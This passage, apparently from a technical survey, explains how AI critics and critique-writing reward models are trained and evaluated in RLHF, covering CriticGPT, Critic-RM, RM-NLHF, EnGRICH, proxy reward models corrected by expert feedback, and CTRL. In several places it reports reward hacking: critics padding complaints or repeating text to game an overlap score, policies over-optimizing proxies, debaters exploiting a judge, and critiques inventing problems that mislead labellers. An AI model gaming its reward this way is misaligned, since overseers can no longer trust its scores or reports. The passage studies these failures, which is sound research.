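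The same contractor then ranked four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made from their own description. They also rated whether each critique caught the inserted bug, missed other serious problems, raised trivial complaints or reported a problem that did not exist. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and PPO trained the critic to score well with it. The critic's reward was therefore based on human opinions of critiques, not on whether a critique led a labeller to the right decision about the code.

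Contractors agreed far more about whether a critique had caught a known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse, at least in automated evaluations by GPT-4. But inserted bugs differ from the ones models make. McAleese and colleagues found that, before they added a search step, CriticGPT had learned to leave out several types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

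### Thoroughness and invented problems

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include something false or trivial. One of the paper's sample critiques includes both. A user asked for a function that opens files only inside the directory `/safedir`, and ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that files in a similarly named directory, such as `/safedir2`, would also pass the check. It also criticized the code for opening files only for reading, though the user had not asked for anything else.

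McAleese and colleagues control this trade-off when the critic generates its text, without retraining it. Their method, Force Sampling Beam Search, makes the critic begin a quotation from the code, which commits it to commenting on something. The critic writes four continuations, the reward model picks the best two, and each of those continues in the same way. After four rounds there are 28 candidate critiques, and the search returns the one with the highest value of

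$$\text{reward-model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and comments on two passages, while another scores 1.4 and comments on four. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the totals are 2.4 and 2.2, so the shorter critique ranks higher. With $\lambda = 0.4$, they are 2.8 and 3.0, so the longer one does. The main version of CriticGPT used a middle setting that gave an average of four comments per critique.

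Nobody knows which setting produces the best policy. McAleese and colleagues said that finding out would take a separate round of RLHF data collection for each setting, which they considered too expensive.

Newer models still show a similar trade-off when they review scientific papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. The top-rated human reviewers' criticisms were correct 92.3% of the time, and three AI reviewers scored 6 to 10 percentage points lower. However, the AI reviewers' correct criticisms were more significant than the humans'. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), which covers a trial at the AAAI-26 conference, survey respondents found AI reviews more thorough than human ones but more likely to overemphasise minor issues and somewhat more likely to contain technical errors.

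### People alone, the critic alone, and both together

McAleese and colleagues compared critiques written by contractors, by CriticGPT, and by contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique and could edit it. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per example. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing their source.

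On inserted bugs, they preferred the model's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The test on naturally occurring errors, which earlier contractors had caught in ChatGPT's answers, is closer to real use:

| Source of the critique | Preferred to a critique by an unassisted person | Coverage of serious problems | Invented problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | (comparison) | Lowest | Fewest |
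| CriticGPT alone | 62.8% | Higher | Most |
| Person with CriticGPT | 60.4% | Higher | In between |

CriticGPT's critiques also beat those of ChatGPT, prompted to act as a critic, 62.7% of the time. The paper gives 69% confidence intervals of a little over two points either way, which are roughly half the width of the usual 95% intervals, so the gap between 62.8% and 60.4% is too small to show that the critic did better without the person. The person did improve accuracy, as the team's critiques contained fewer invented problems and trivial complaints than model critiques of similar coverage.

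OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reported that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This figure is how often another trainer preferred the assisted person's critique, so it doesn't measure how often an assisted person picks the better of two answers.

This test set also favours the unassisted person because it contains only errors that some person had already noticed. McAleese and colleagues looked for unnoticed errors by running CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly not about code, that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and 24% of the time they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When second contractors reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. CriticGPT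 probably found many real errors, but the two percentages are not directly comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and reading the critiques may have persuaded some reviewers to give lower ratings.

### Whether assisted judgements are more accurate

An appendix to the CriticGPT paper contains a more direct test. For difficult competition problems, McAleese and colleagues paired a program that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct program and could not run the code. Critiques did not significantly help them. The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage because they had sampled ChatGPT many times to find a correct solution but gave the critic only one attempt at each program. They also used an early critic without the search step. Still, this is the second OpenAI experiment in which labellers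 chose between two answers, and model-written critiques did not produce a clear gain in either.

In a later fact-checking study, *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked crowdworkers to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The researchers' AI assistant searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Alone, the assistant was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while individual people averaged 75.1%. People did better than the assistant on the 280 sentences where it had low confidence, and Jain and colleagues tested whether its output could help people on those sentences.

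Most forms of help made no significant difference. Search results with quoted evidence raised accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%, but adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict removed the benefit. Those additions helped when the assistant was right and hurt when it was wrong. The evidence alone also helped when the assistant was right, but did no harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues chose the sentences on which the assistant was least reliable, so this is a hard test of it. On easier sentences, following its verdict would usually be correct.

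The benefit didn't last into a later round, in which practised raters averaged 82.7% on the full set without help. Evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores reduced it. A critic that helps new labellers may therefore make experienced ones less accurate.

A typical critique is closer to reasoning and a verdict than to evidence. "This loop is unsafe" relies on the labeller trusting the critic, whereas "With one valid session, two expired ones and another valid one, the second expired session remains" gives the labeller a case to run. If the fact-checking results carry over to code, critiques with a specific case should help more and do less damage when the critic is wrong, but this still needs testing.

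### When a critique is persuasive and wrong

Labellers most need a critic when they can't easily evaluate an answer themselves, but they may then be equally unable to evaluate the critique. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that a misleading critique of a good answer may be indistinguishable from a good critique of a poor one. OpenAI reported that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing a critic model's descriptions of problems that didn't exist.

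Contractors working with CriticGPT often deleted its comments, and their final critiques contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own, so they did not simply accept what they read. But they let some false claims through, since their critiques still contained more invented problems than those of people working alone. They also had most of an hour and could run the code. Saunders and colleagues put the time for an ordinary comparison at several minutes, which gives a labeller much less opportunity to check.

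CriticGPT's training gives limited protection against false comments. A contractor who inserted a bug knows whether a critique describes it correctly, but may not know whether the critique's other comments are true. A false comment that sounds expert could therefore raise the critique's rank, and reinforcement learning would then encourage more such comments.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that a critic helps a weaker judge under some conditions. The judges were language models, and their labels were checked against test suites or answer keys. In three of five model pairings, a critic made the judge's labels more accurate, mostly because the judge stopped approving wrong answers. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better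 than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked far fewer claims once it had a critique to read. It is unknown whether people behave the same way, but before using a critic with human labellers, a developer could measure whether it is better than they are at telling right answers from wrong ones and whether they check fewer claims when they have its critiques.

Another possible safeguard is a second model that argues the opposite side. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people on questions about unfamiliar science and technology. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When one copy argued for an assigned answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change. The gain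 from debate is less impressive than it looks because participants started below the 50% expected from guessing. The single adviser also had to defend the false answer half the time, which makes it a harder test than a critic trained to find real flaws. In the fact-checking study, a one-turn debate avoided over-reliance but didn't make people more accurate either.

For matters of taste, nobody can check the critique against a correct answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of people who were shown a model's suggestions while labelling text, warns of anchoring, a bias towards the first plausible option. Two contractors who disagree about how much explanation an answer needs could both defer to the critic. Their agreement would look like a sign of better data, but their labels would reflect the critic's preference instead of their own.

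### From assisted labels to a better policy

It is untested whether training on critic-assisted labels produces a better policy than training on unassisted ones. McAleese and colleagues describe that comparison as the ideal evaluation, but it was too expensive to run, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy. Saunders and colleagues had left training on assisted evaluations as a next step, and the later experiments with human judges did not train policies on the judgements either. In 2024 OpenAI said it was starting to integrate models like CriticGPT into its labelling, but its announcement contains no results from policies trained that way.

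A critic could make labels more accurate on average but still make the policy worse on some requests, if it removes many scattered errors and introduces one consistent error. Suppose labellers compare correct session code with a buggy version. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if they prefer the correct code with probability $p$, the reward model learns a score difference of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ in its favour. The difference is 0.85 at 70% and 1.39 at 80%. Both values train the policy towards the correct code, so reducing random carelessness strengthens the signal without changing its direction. But if the critic regularly invents a memory problem in the correct version, which builds a new list, and labellers choose that version only 45% of the time, the difference becomes -0.20 and training favours the bug. McAleese and colleagues raise the same concern about consistent biases in labels.

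A fair experiment would also give both policies the same labelling budget, since unassisted labellers can improve by pooling their judgements. In the fact-checking study, a majority vote of five or six people raised accuracy on the full set from 75.1% to 80.6%. Pooling does little to correct errors that most people make, and a critic can help most with those.

The closest results from actual training use AI judges. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues in which training through debate reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) compared with ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They also cite a study by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker model as judge improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

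## Critics that supply the reward

A critic can also serve as the reward model. It writes a critique of one answer or a pair and ends with a score or choice, which becomes the policy's reward. Researchers call such a critic a generative reward model. This approach is attractive because a critic that writes can learn from a person's reasons as well as their choice.

### What a preference label leaves out

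Suppose a contractor prefers the longer session code because the short version leaves an expired session in the list. The label records only which answer won. It would look the same if the contractor simply liked long answers, or liked the comments in the code. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, describe an ordinary reward model's score as an approximation to a weighted sum:

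$$r(x,y) \approx \sum_k w_k z_k$$

Each $z_k$ is a quality such as accuracy, politeness or length, and $w_k$ is its importance in this particular comparison. The label doesn't reveal the weights, so the reward model has to infer them from patterns across thousands of pairs. If preferred answers are usually longer, it may reward length even where length didn't affect the choice. One sentence from the contractor about the skipped session would make the reason for the choice in that pair clear.

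Earlier work, including *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback* and *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024), used written feedback to train the policy. More recent methods use it to train the judge, which then scores every answer the policy produces.

### Critiques that only a label has checked

The earlier result needed no written human feedback. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write ten critiques of every answer in a set of preference pairs, each scoring the answer from 1 to 10. They kept a pair only if the preferred answer had the higher average score. The same model then either summarised the critiques or rated them so that the researchers could keep the best two. People had supplied the preferences in the public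 datasets, while for mathematics problems a correct solution counted as the preferred one.

The resulting model, Critic-RM, learns to write critiques and to score an answer after reading its own critique. Its loss is a weighted sum of the two tasks:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda(t)\,\ell_{\mathrm{critique}} + \big(1-\lambda(t)\big)\,\ell_{\mathrm{reward}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ stays at 1 for the first of two passes through the data and then falls steadily to 0.1. Yu and colleagues chose this schedule because critique writing benefits from varied examples, whereas reward models tend to overfit after more than one pass.

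On RewardBench, a standard set of preference pairs, Critic-RM scored 89.6% with summarised critiques and 90.5% with ranked ones. An ordinary reward model trained on the same data as Critic-RM scored 86.4%. The paper's headline gain of 3.7% to 7.3% combines two comparisons. The gain over the ordinary reward model is 3.7% to 4.7% in relative terms, or three to four percentage points, and most of it came from safety questions. The larger gains are over Llama-3.1-405B, a bigger model that judged the answers without training on that data. A tenth of the labelled training pairs was enough for Critic-RM to beat the ordinary reward model.

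Yu and colleagues used Critic-RM's scores to pick the highest-scoring of 16 sampled answers per prompt, which improved results on a chat benchmark, but they did not train a policy on the scores. Picking from 16 answers exploits a reward model's errors far less than thousands of training steps do, so this experiment provides little evidence about over-optimization. Another weakness is that the filter tests only whether the scores agree with the label, so a critique that favours the longer session code for its neat comments passes just as easily as one that finds the skipped session.

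### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Critics often pick the same answer as human annotators but for different reasons. Wang and colleagues studied such agreements using HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explained their preferences. When the model and the annotators chose the same answer, the model's critique failed to match the human reasons in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter critic trained only on verdicts. The mismatch was very rare in mathematics because it is hard to reach the right number through invalid reasoning. A critic choosing between two answers, however, will be right half the time by guessing, and training on verdicts rewards those correct guesses.

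*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two models making the same choice for different reasons. A user wanted adverts for an app called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both preferred the second of two sets, as the human expert had. The reasons o3 gave were that the first set broke the limit and did not name the app. The reasons o3-mini cited were the second set's emoji and its heading, which described the adverts as under 100 characters, but it did not check their length. Of the expert's four points, o3 gave three and o3-mini gave none.

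A policy trained on o3-mini's verdicts could learn to put that heading above adverts of any length. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) saw something consistent with this. They trained the same Qwen3-8B policy with two critics whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on outside tests and the other collapsed. The critic behind the collapse had given unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, compared with 40% for the other critic.

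The comparison covers only two critics, which also differed in size and training, so it cannot establish the cause. Gemini 3 Pro, rather than human annotators, wrote the reference reasons, by merging annotators' comments for HelpSteer3 and justifying a known label for the other two benchmarks. Even so, benchmark accuracy clearly did not predict which critic was safe to train against.

### Comparing a critique with a person's

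RM-NLHF, the method in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, rewards a critic for making the same arguments as a person. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, extracts only the main arguments from the human's and the critic's critiques and measures their overlap using F1. This score combines precision (the share of the critic's arguments that the person also made) with recall (the share of the person's arguments that the critic also made). If the person made two arguments and the critic made three, with one in common, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4. With two in common, F1 is 0.8.

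The critic's reward is then

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 & \text{if the verdict is right and F1} \le 0.5 \\ 1+\lambda & \text{if the verdict is right and F1} > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. Suppose GRPO samples four critiques of the session code and all four choose the correct version, but only the first and last mention the skipped session. Rewarding verdicts alone gives four equal rewards and no signal. With RM-NLHF's reward, the advantages are +1, -1, -1, +1, for any positive $\lambda$, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

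The human critique matters because models are poor at judging a critique directly. On 49 critiques that the researchers had checked by hand, GPT-5 mini was right 49% of the time when asked whether a critique was correct, and 86% of the time when it compared the critique's main arguments with those of the human critique. But human critiques don't list every fault in an answer, so a critic that finds a real bug the annotator missed gets no credit and loses precision.

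The critics also learned to exploit the reward during training. When Wang and colleagues rewarded recall alone, the critic listed more and more complaints, which made it more likely to match the person's, and its benchmark accuracy fell. Rewarding F1 discouraged this, but in long runs the critic began repeating the same critique, so they had to add an instruction to check for repetition before measuring overlap.

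Only 36,000 of the 164,000 training pairs came with human critiques. For the rest, Wang and colleagues trained a network, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the prompt, the two answers and the critic's text. MetaRM thus evaluates the critic, which later evaluates the policy. When the researchers trained MetaRM once and froze it, its accuracy started out good but declined as the critic's writing changed. Its accuracy stayed high only when they updated it at every step on the critic's latest output for the pairs with human critiques.

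The effect on the finished critics was smaller than one would expect from that decline. In experiments with two starting models, adding a frozen MetaRM raised average accuracy by 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points compared with rewarding only the verdicts on label-only pairs. Updating MetaRM online added another 0.6 to 0.8 points, but updating it with a higher learning rate and two passes per round gave worse results than keeping it frozen.

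In its main results, the paper reports an average of 64.8% over seven benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter critic, against 61.6% for the same training without the human-critique reward. The seven scores it lists average 63.4%, however, so the gain is 1.9 points rather than 3.2. Three ordinary reward models of about 8 billion parameters, trained on different data, scored between 65.7% and 68.7%. At this size, then, the model that wrote critiques did not judge better than models that gave only a score. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 73.0%, just ahead of a 70-billion-parameter ordinary reward model at 71.8%.

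Wang and colleagues also trained policies with the small critic. The critic only compares pairs, so they scored the sampled answers through a knockout tournament in which an answer drops out after two losses. After 100 steps, four AI judges preferred the resulting policy's answers 52% of the time and those of a policy trained with the verdict-only critic 39% of the time, with the rest tied. The first policy's answers were also shorter, so a bias toward longer answers doesn't explain the result.

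### Keeping the points separate

RM-NLHF reduces a human critique to one bit, which says whether the overlap passed 0.5. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, try to preserve more of it. A stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, first turns each human critique into a rubric, a list of points that a good critique of those answers should make. A rubric generator learns to write such lists from the prompt and answers alone, so it also works on pairs that no person has commented on. A second model, the verifier, labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the critic's text. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ for the three counts, the score is

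$$q = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

If a rubric for the session code has four points, a critique that matches two, omits one and misstates one scores $4/7$, or 0.57. If it had omitted the misstated point instead, it would score $4/6$, or 0.67, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission does. A critique earns $1+\lambda q$ if its verdict is right and nothing if it is wrong.

EnGRICH also uses the separate labels when all the sampled critiques reach the wrong verdict, which gives GRPO no training signal. It picks one critique, shows the critic which points it missed or misstated, and prompts it for a revision without revealing the right verdict. If the revision reaches the right verdict, it replaces the original, and the critic trains on it as if the critic had written it from the prompt and answers alone. The rubric may still hint strongly at which answer is better, and Li and colleagues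 did not compare the guided revision with sampling another critique.

They trained on 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with labels only, and compared methods from two starting models. The figures are average accuracy over seven benchmarks:

| Training of the critic | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| GRPO on verdicts alone | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3% | 67.2% |
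| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

In this comparison, RM-NLHF hardly differs from training on verdicts alone. Li and colleagues ran RM-NLHF themselves with less data than its inventors used, so their results may understate its performance. Still, the table and the corrected average above suggest that a single similarity score captures only a little of the information in human critiques.

EnGRICH's gain depends on continuing to train the rubric generator alongside the critic. When the generator is frozen after its initial training, the Gemma critic's average falls to 66.7%, lower than with GRPO on verdicts alone. The human critiques also seem to matter. When Li and colleagues kept the 60,000 pairs fixed and raised the number with human critiques from zero to 12,000, both accuracy and critique quality improved.

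In the final test, they trained a small Qwen policy for 100 steps against each Gemma critic. On IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers obey explicit instructions, the policy started at 84.8%. Its score fell slightly to 83.7% with the verdict-only critic and 84.1% with the RM-NLHF critic, and rose to 87.1% with EnGRICH's. This is a small gain from a short run, but because a program scored the answers, it can't be explained by the critic and an AI judge having similar preferences.

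### Returning to the expert during training

All of these critics were finished before the policy started training. Ye and Benton instead collected new expert feedback as the policy changed. They focused on tasks where an expert can judge answers well but has time for only a few. They used a proxy reward model to score the policy's answers and the expert's feedback to correct the proxy.

The procedure, in the version that worked best, has these steps:

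1. Collect the expert's written gradings of answers from the untrained policy, and fine-tune the proxy to reproduce them.
2. Train the policy with GRPO against the proxy's scores for a few hundred steps.
3. Sample answers from the current policy and have the expert grade them.
4. Fine-tune the proxy on the new gradings, then continue training the policy from where it stopped.

In one setting, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories and Claude Opus 4.1 played the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned the best first experiment for a proposal in AI alignment research, and Claude Opus 4.5 played the expert. The expert wrote a detailed critique, deliberated about the score, and gave a number from 0 to 100. The proxy started as a copy of the policy's model, so it was much weaker than the expert.

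Ye and Benton measured success as the performance gap recovered:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{J_{\mathrm{method}} - J_{\mathrm{start}}}{J_{\mathrm{max}} - J_{\mathrm{start}}}$$

Here $J$ is the expert's average score for the policy's answers. $J_{\mathrm{max}}$ comes from training a policy directly on the expert's scores, which took up to about 100,000 gradings, far too many for a human expert. This training raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. The runs were stopped by hand when the policy's outputs began to lose variety, so 100% means matching the score reached at that point, not the highest possible score.

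With no expert feedback to learn from, the proxy recovered 8% of the gap for stories (about 3 points) and 39% for plans (about 7 points). Even these figures depend on some expert help, because Ye and Benton had the expert check the policy every 50 to 100 steps and counted the result from just before the policy's score began to fall.

| How the proxy learned from the expert | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
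|---|---|---|
| It did not | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics or examples in its prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, smaller budget | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, larger budget | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

The sample savings are relative to training directly on the expert's scores.

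The in-context methods in the second row change the proxy's instructions and leave its weights fixed. A strong model read ten answers graded by both the expert and the proxy, then wrote a rubric to bring the proxy's grades closer to the expert's. Ye and Benton generated many such prompts, kept the three whose grades best matched the expert's, and rewrote them when the policy began to over-optimize. The first rewrite helped in the story setting, but later ones added little. For research plans, the proxy did no better with the rubrics than without them. Putting complete grading examples in a shared prompt mostly failed, although examples tailored to each story topic also reached about 35%. Choosing answers on which the proxy was least certain, or disagreed most with the expert, worked no better than choosing at random.

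In the story setting, fine-tuning the proxy on a small number of expert gradings made it agree less with the expert, and it took thousands of gradings to reverse this. The smallest number that recovered 80% was 3,000 at the start plus 1,500 per round. This is far fewer than 100,000, but it is still a lot of work for a human expert who has to write a page about each story.

### Words against numbers

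Ye and Benton also trained a proxy on the expert's scores without the critiques. They used as much data as in the largest story run, which recovered the whole gap. The policy over-optimized within 200 steps in every round. Each update brought the proxy back into agreement with the expert, but the policy soon exploited new errors.

This is the strongest evidence in the section for written feedback, but the comparison changes two things at once. The score-only proxy gave its number immediately through an added numerical output, whereas the other proxy wrote a critique before scoring. Some of the difference may therefore come from reasoning before the score rather than from what the expert wrote. Testing a proxy that writes its own critique but is trained only on whether its final score matches the expert's would separate the two explanations.

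In a second experiment, Ye and Benton showed the proxy the expert's critique while it graded an answer, discarded any grading that mentioned the critique, and fine-tuned the proxy to produce the remaining gradings without seeing it. The proxy closed about 80% of the gap whether or not it had also seen the expert's score. So the score was redundant once the proxy had seen the critique, at least when the expert was another language model that wrote at length. This is convenient for human experts, who often find it easier to explain what is wrong with a story than to decide whether it deserves a 61 or a 64.

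In all these experiments, a stronger model stood in for the human expert and also did the final marking, so the percentages measure how well a policy learned to produce what one Claude model rates highly. Human experts disagree with one another and write less than a model does. The experiments covered only two tasks, with one or two random seeds per method, and Ye and Benton saw substantial variation between runs that differed only in the seed. The differences between 8%, 35% and 80% are probably too large for this variation to explain. The story policy trained without a KL penalty, so the 200-step figure may not carry over to ordinary RLHF.

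### Predicting whether a proxy will work

A developer would like to know how good a proxy is before spending a training run on it. Ye and Benton derive a measure from what a single training step does to the expert's average score. If a step changes the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ by $\Delta\pi(y|x)$, that average changes by

$$\Delta J_{\mathrm{exp}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \Delta\pi(y|x)\, R_{\mathrm{exp}}(x,y)\Big]$$

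As an approximation, take the change in probability to be proportional to the answer's current probability and to its advantage under the proxy: $\Delta\pi \approx \eta\,\pi\,A_{\mathrm{pr}}$. Substituting this gives

$$\Delta J_{\mathrm{exp}} \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\mathrm{exp}}\,A_{\mathrm{pr}}\big] = \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_{\mathrm{exp}}\,A_{\mathrm{pr}}\big]$$

The last step works because the proxy's advantages average zero on each prompt, so subtracting the expert's average score for that prompt changes nothing. Dividing by the standard deviations turns the product into a correlation, which Ye and Benton average over prompts:

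$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_y[A_{\mathrm{exp}}A_{\mathrm{pr}}\mid x]}{\sigma[A_{\mathrm{exp}}\mid x]\;\sigma[A_{\mathrm{pr}}\mid x]}\right]$$

Suppose the expert gives four stories scores of 70, 60, 60 and 50, and the proxy gives them 80, 80, 60 and 60. The expert's advantages are +10, 0, 0 and -10, and the proxy's are +10, +10, -10 and -10. Their average product is 50 and the standard deviations are about 7.1 and 10, so the correlation is 0.71. A small step towards the stories the proxy scores highly should also raise the expert's scores.

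Training takes thousands of steps, though, and the policy soon writes stories unlike those four. If it learns a rambling style that the proxy scores at 95 and the expert at 20, the earlier correlation would not have predicted this, because the sample contained no such story. Ye and Benton found that their one-step forecasts overwhelmingly predicted gains, even while the expert's score was falling. They suspect the cause is sudden failures, such as incoherence or excessive length, which lower the score much faster than ordinary improvements raise it.

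Averaging correlations can also mislead even when the policy doesn't change. Suppose the correlation is +0.8 on a prompt where the expert's scores have a standard deviation of 2, and -0.4 on a prompt where they have a standard deviation of 10. The average correlation is +0.2. But if the proxy's scores have the same standard deviation on both prompts, the predicted change is proportional to $0.8 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 10 = -2.4$, so the step should make the policy worse.

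Work outside language models had already found that optimizing a proxy reward can lower the true reward even when the two are positively correlated. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) measured the correlation in four simulated environments where agents exploited a flawed reward at the expense of the true one, and found it negative in only one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as optimizing a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a starting policy, but ending with a lower true reward than that policy achieved.

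The measure is still useful for choosing between proxies made in similar ways. Among rubric prompts, those with higher correlation usually led to better policies. Measuring the correlation reliably takes around a thousand expert gradings, and the result depends on when it is measured. Ye and Benton took the fine-tuned proxies from successive rounds and trained a fresh Qwen3-8B policy against each one. On answers close to the untrained policy's, all the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well. After several hundred training steps, the later proxies agreed with the expert more. The proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the first-round proxy did not, having learned only from the untrained policy's stories.

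## What a critic should be rewarded for

A critic that supplies the reward affects the policy only through its final score or choice. In the critique-and-revision loop, the policy reads the critique itself. The policy answers a prompt $x$ with a first answer $y_0$, the critic reads both and writes a critique $c$, and the policy then writes a revision $y_1$. Developers can train the critic by rewarding critiques that lead to better answers, so nobody has to decide whether a critique was well written. However, a revision can succeed or fail for reasons that have little to do with the critique.

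### Judging an answer and helping to fix it

The critic must tell right answers from wrong ones (discriminability), and its comments on a wrong answer must lead to a better revision (helpfulness). Suppose the policy's session code deletes items from a list while looping over it. The comment "This code is incorrect" is accurate but doesn't identify the bug, so the policy may respond by renaming the variables. "The loop skips the item after each deletion, so build a new list" is more helpful because it explains the bug and how to fix it. If the first answer already builds a new list, the best critique suggests no changes.

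Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, describe the loop with two probabilities. Let $k$ be the chance that a right answer stays right after a critique, and $f$ the chance that a wrong one gets fixed. A round of critique and revision then changes accuracy from $a_0$ to

$$a_1 = k\,a_0 + f\,(1-a_0)$$

In their simulation, 10% of first answers are right. A weak critic has $k = 0.7$ and $f = 0.15$, and a strong one has $k = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$. One round raises accuracy to 20.5% with the weak critic and 36% with the strong one. If the probabilities never changed, accuracy would level off at $f/(1-k+f)$, which is 33% for the weak critic and 75% for the strong one. Real policies will usually do worse, because the problems still unsolved after several rounds are the hard ones.

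A critic that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones doesn't necessarily write helpful critiques. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned critics on about 10,000 critiques by a stronger model, keeping only those with the right verdict, and tested the critics on problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. For Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the verdicts from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the accuracy of answers after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The critiques often located an error without explaining how to correct it.

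The 80.6% figure is less impressive than it looks because only 14.4% of the policy's first answers were right. In an ordinary sample of those answers, a critic that rejected everything would be correct about 86% of the time. The experiment with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a stronger reasoning model, avoids this problem because about half of that model's first answers were right. In that experiment, verdict accuracy rose from 71.5% to 78.9%, but accuracy after revision fell from 52.1% to 51.4%.

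### Paying for a successful revision

Yao, Heinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Retroformer*, trained the model that writes notes between attempts, a job that Reflexion gives to an untrained model. GPT-3 or GPT-4 acted as the frozen policy, and a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the notes. Its reward was the change in the environment's total reward from one attempt to the next:

$$r = G_{i+1} - G_i$$

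The policy's sampling temperature was set to zero so that most of any change in its answer would come from the note. One question asked for a Teen Titans spin-off series, but the policy had answered with both the original series and the spin-off. The untrained model's note repeated the failed steps as a new plan, while the trained model's note directed the policy to the words "spinoff series".

With GPT-3 as the policy and one retry, success on ALFWorld was 77% with Reflexion and 98% with the trained notes model. The gain was much smaller on HotPotQA, a question-answering benchmark (42% to 48% on 100 questions), and there was no clear gain on the simulated shopping site. The notes model had been trained on other tasks from the same environments, so some of the ALFWorld gain may come from familiarity with that environment rather than a general skill at diagnosing failures.

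Xie and colleagues' method, CTRL, applies the same idea to programming. The critic earns 1 if the revised program passes all its unit tests and 0 otherwise. Training begins with supervised fine-tuning on critiques written by a model that could see the test results. GRPO then compares several critiques of the same program, each of which a fixed copy of Qwen2.5-Coder uses to write a revision. Xie and colleagues also tried PPO, but its value function gave noisy estimates of critique quality and training was unstable.

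On the CodeContests programming benchmark, the results were as follows, with every figure a percentage of all problems:

| Critic | Passes after revision | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | | |
| Untrained | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

The second and third critics reach the same final accuracy in different ways. The fine-tuned critic fixes more programs but also breaks more. It breaks 38% of the programs that were right at first. Reinforcement learning reduced that share to 11%. About two-thirds of the 3.4 points it added to accuracy came from breaking fewer programs, and the rest from fixing more. The critic trained this way also raised the pass rate of GPT-4o, a stronger policy than the one it trained with, from 20.6% to 23.0%.

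### Timid and aggressive critics

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, investigated what happens when the critic's reward depends only on the policy's two answers. They used Qwen2.5-3B on school mathematics problems, with an answer key as the source of reward, and compared three ways of scoring the four possible outcomes:

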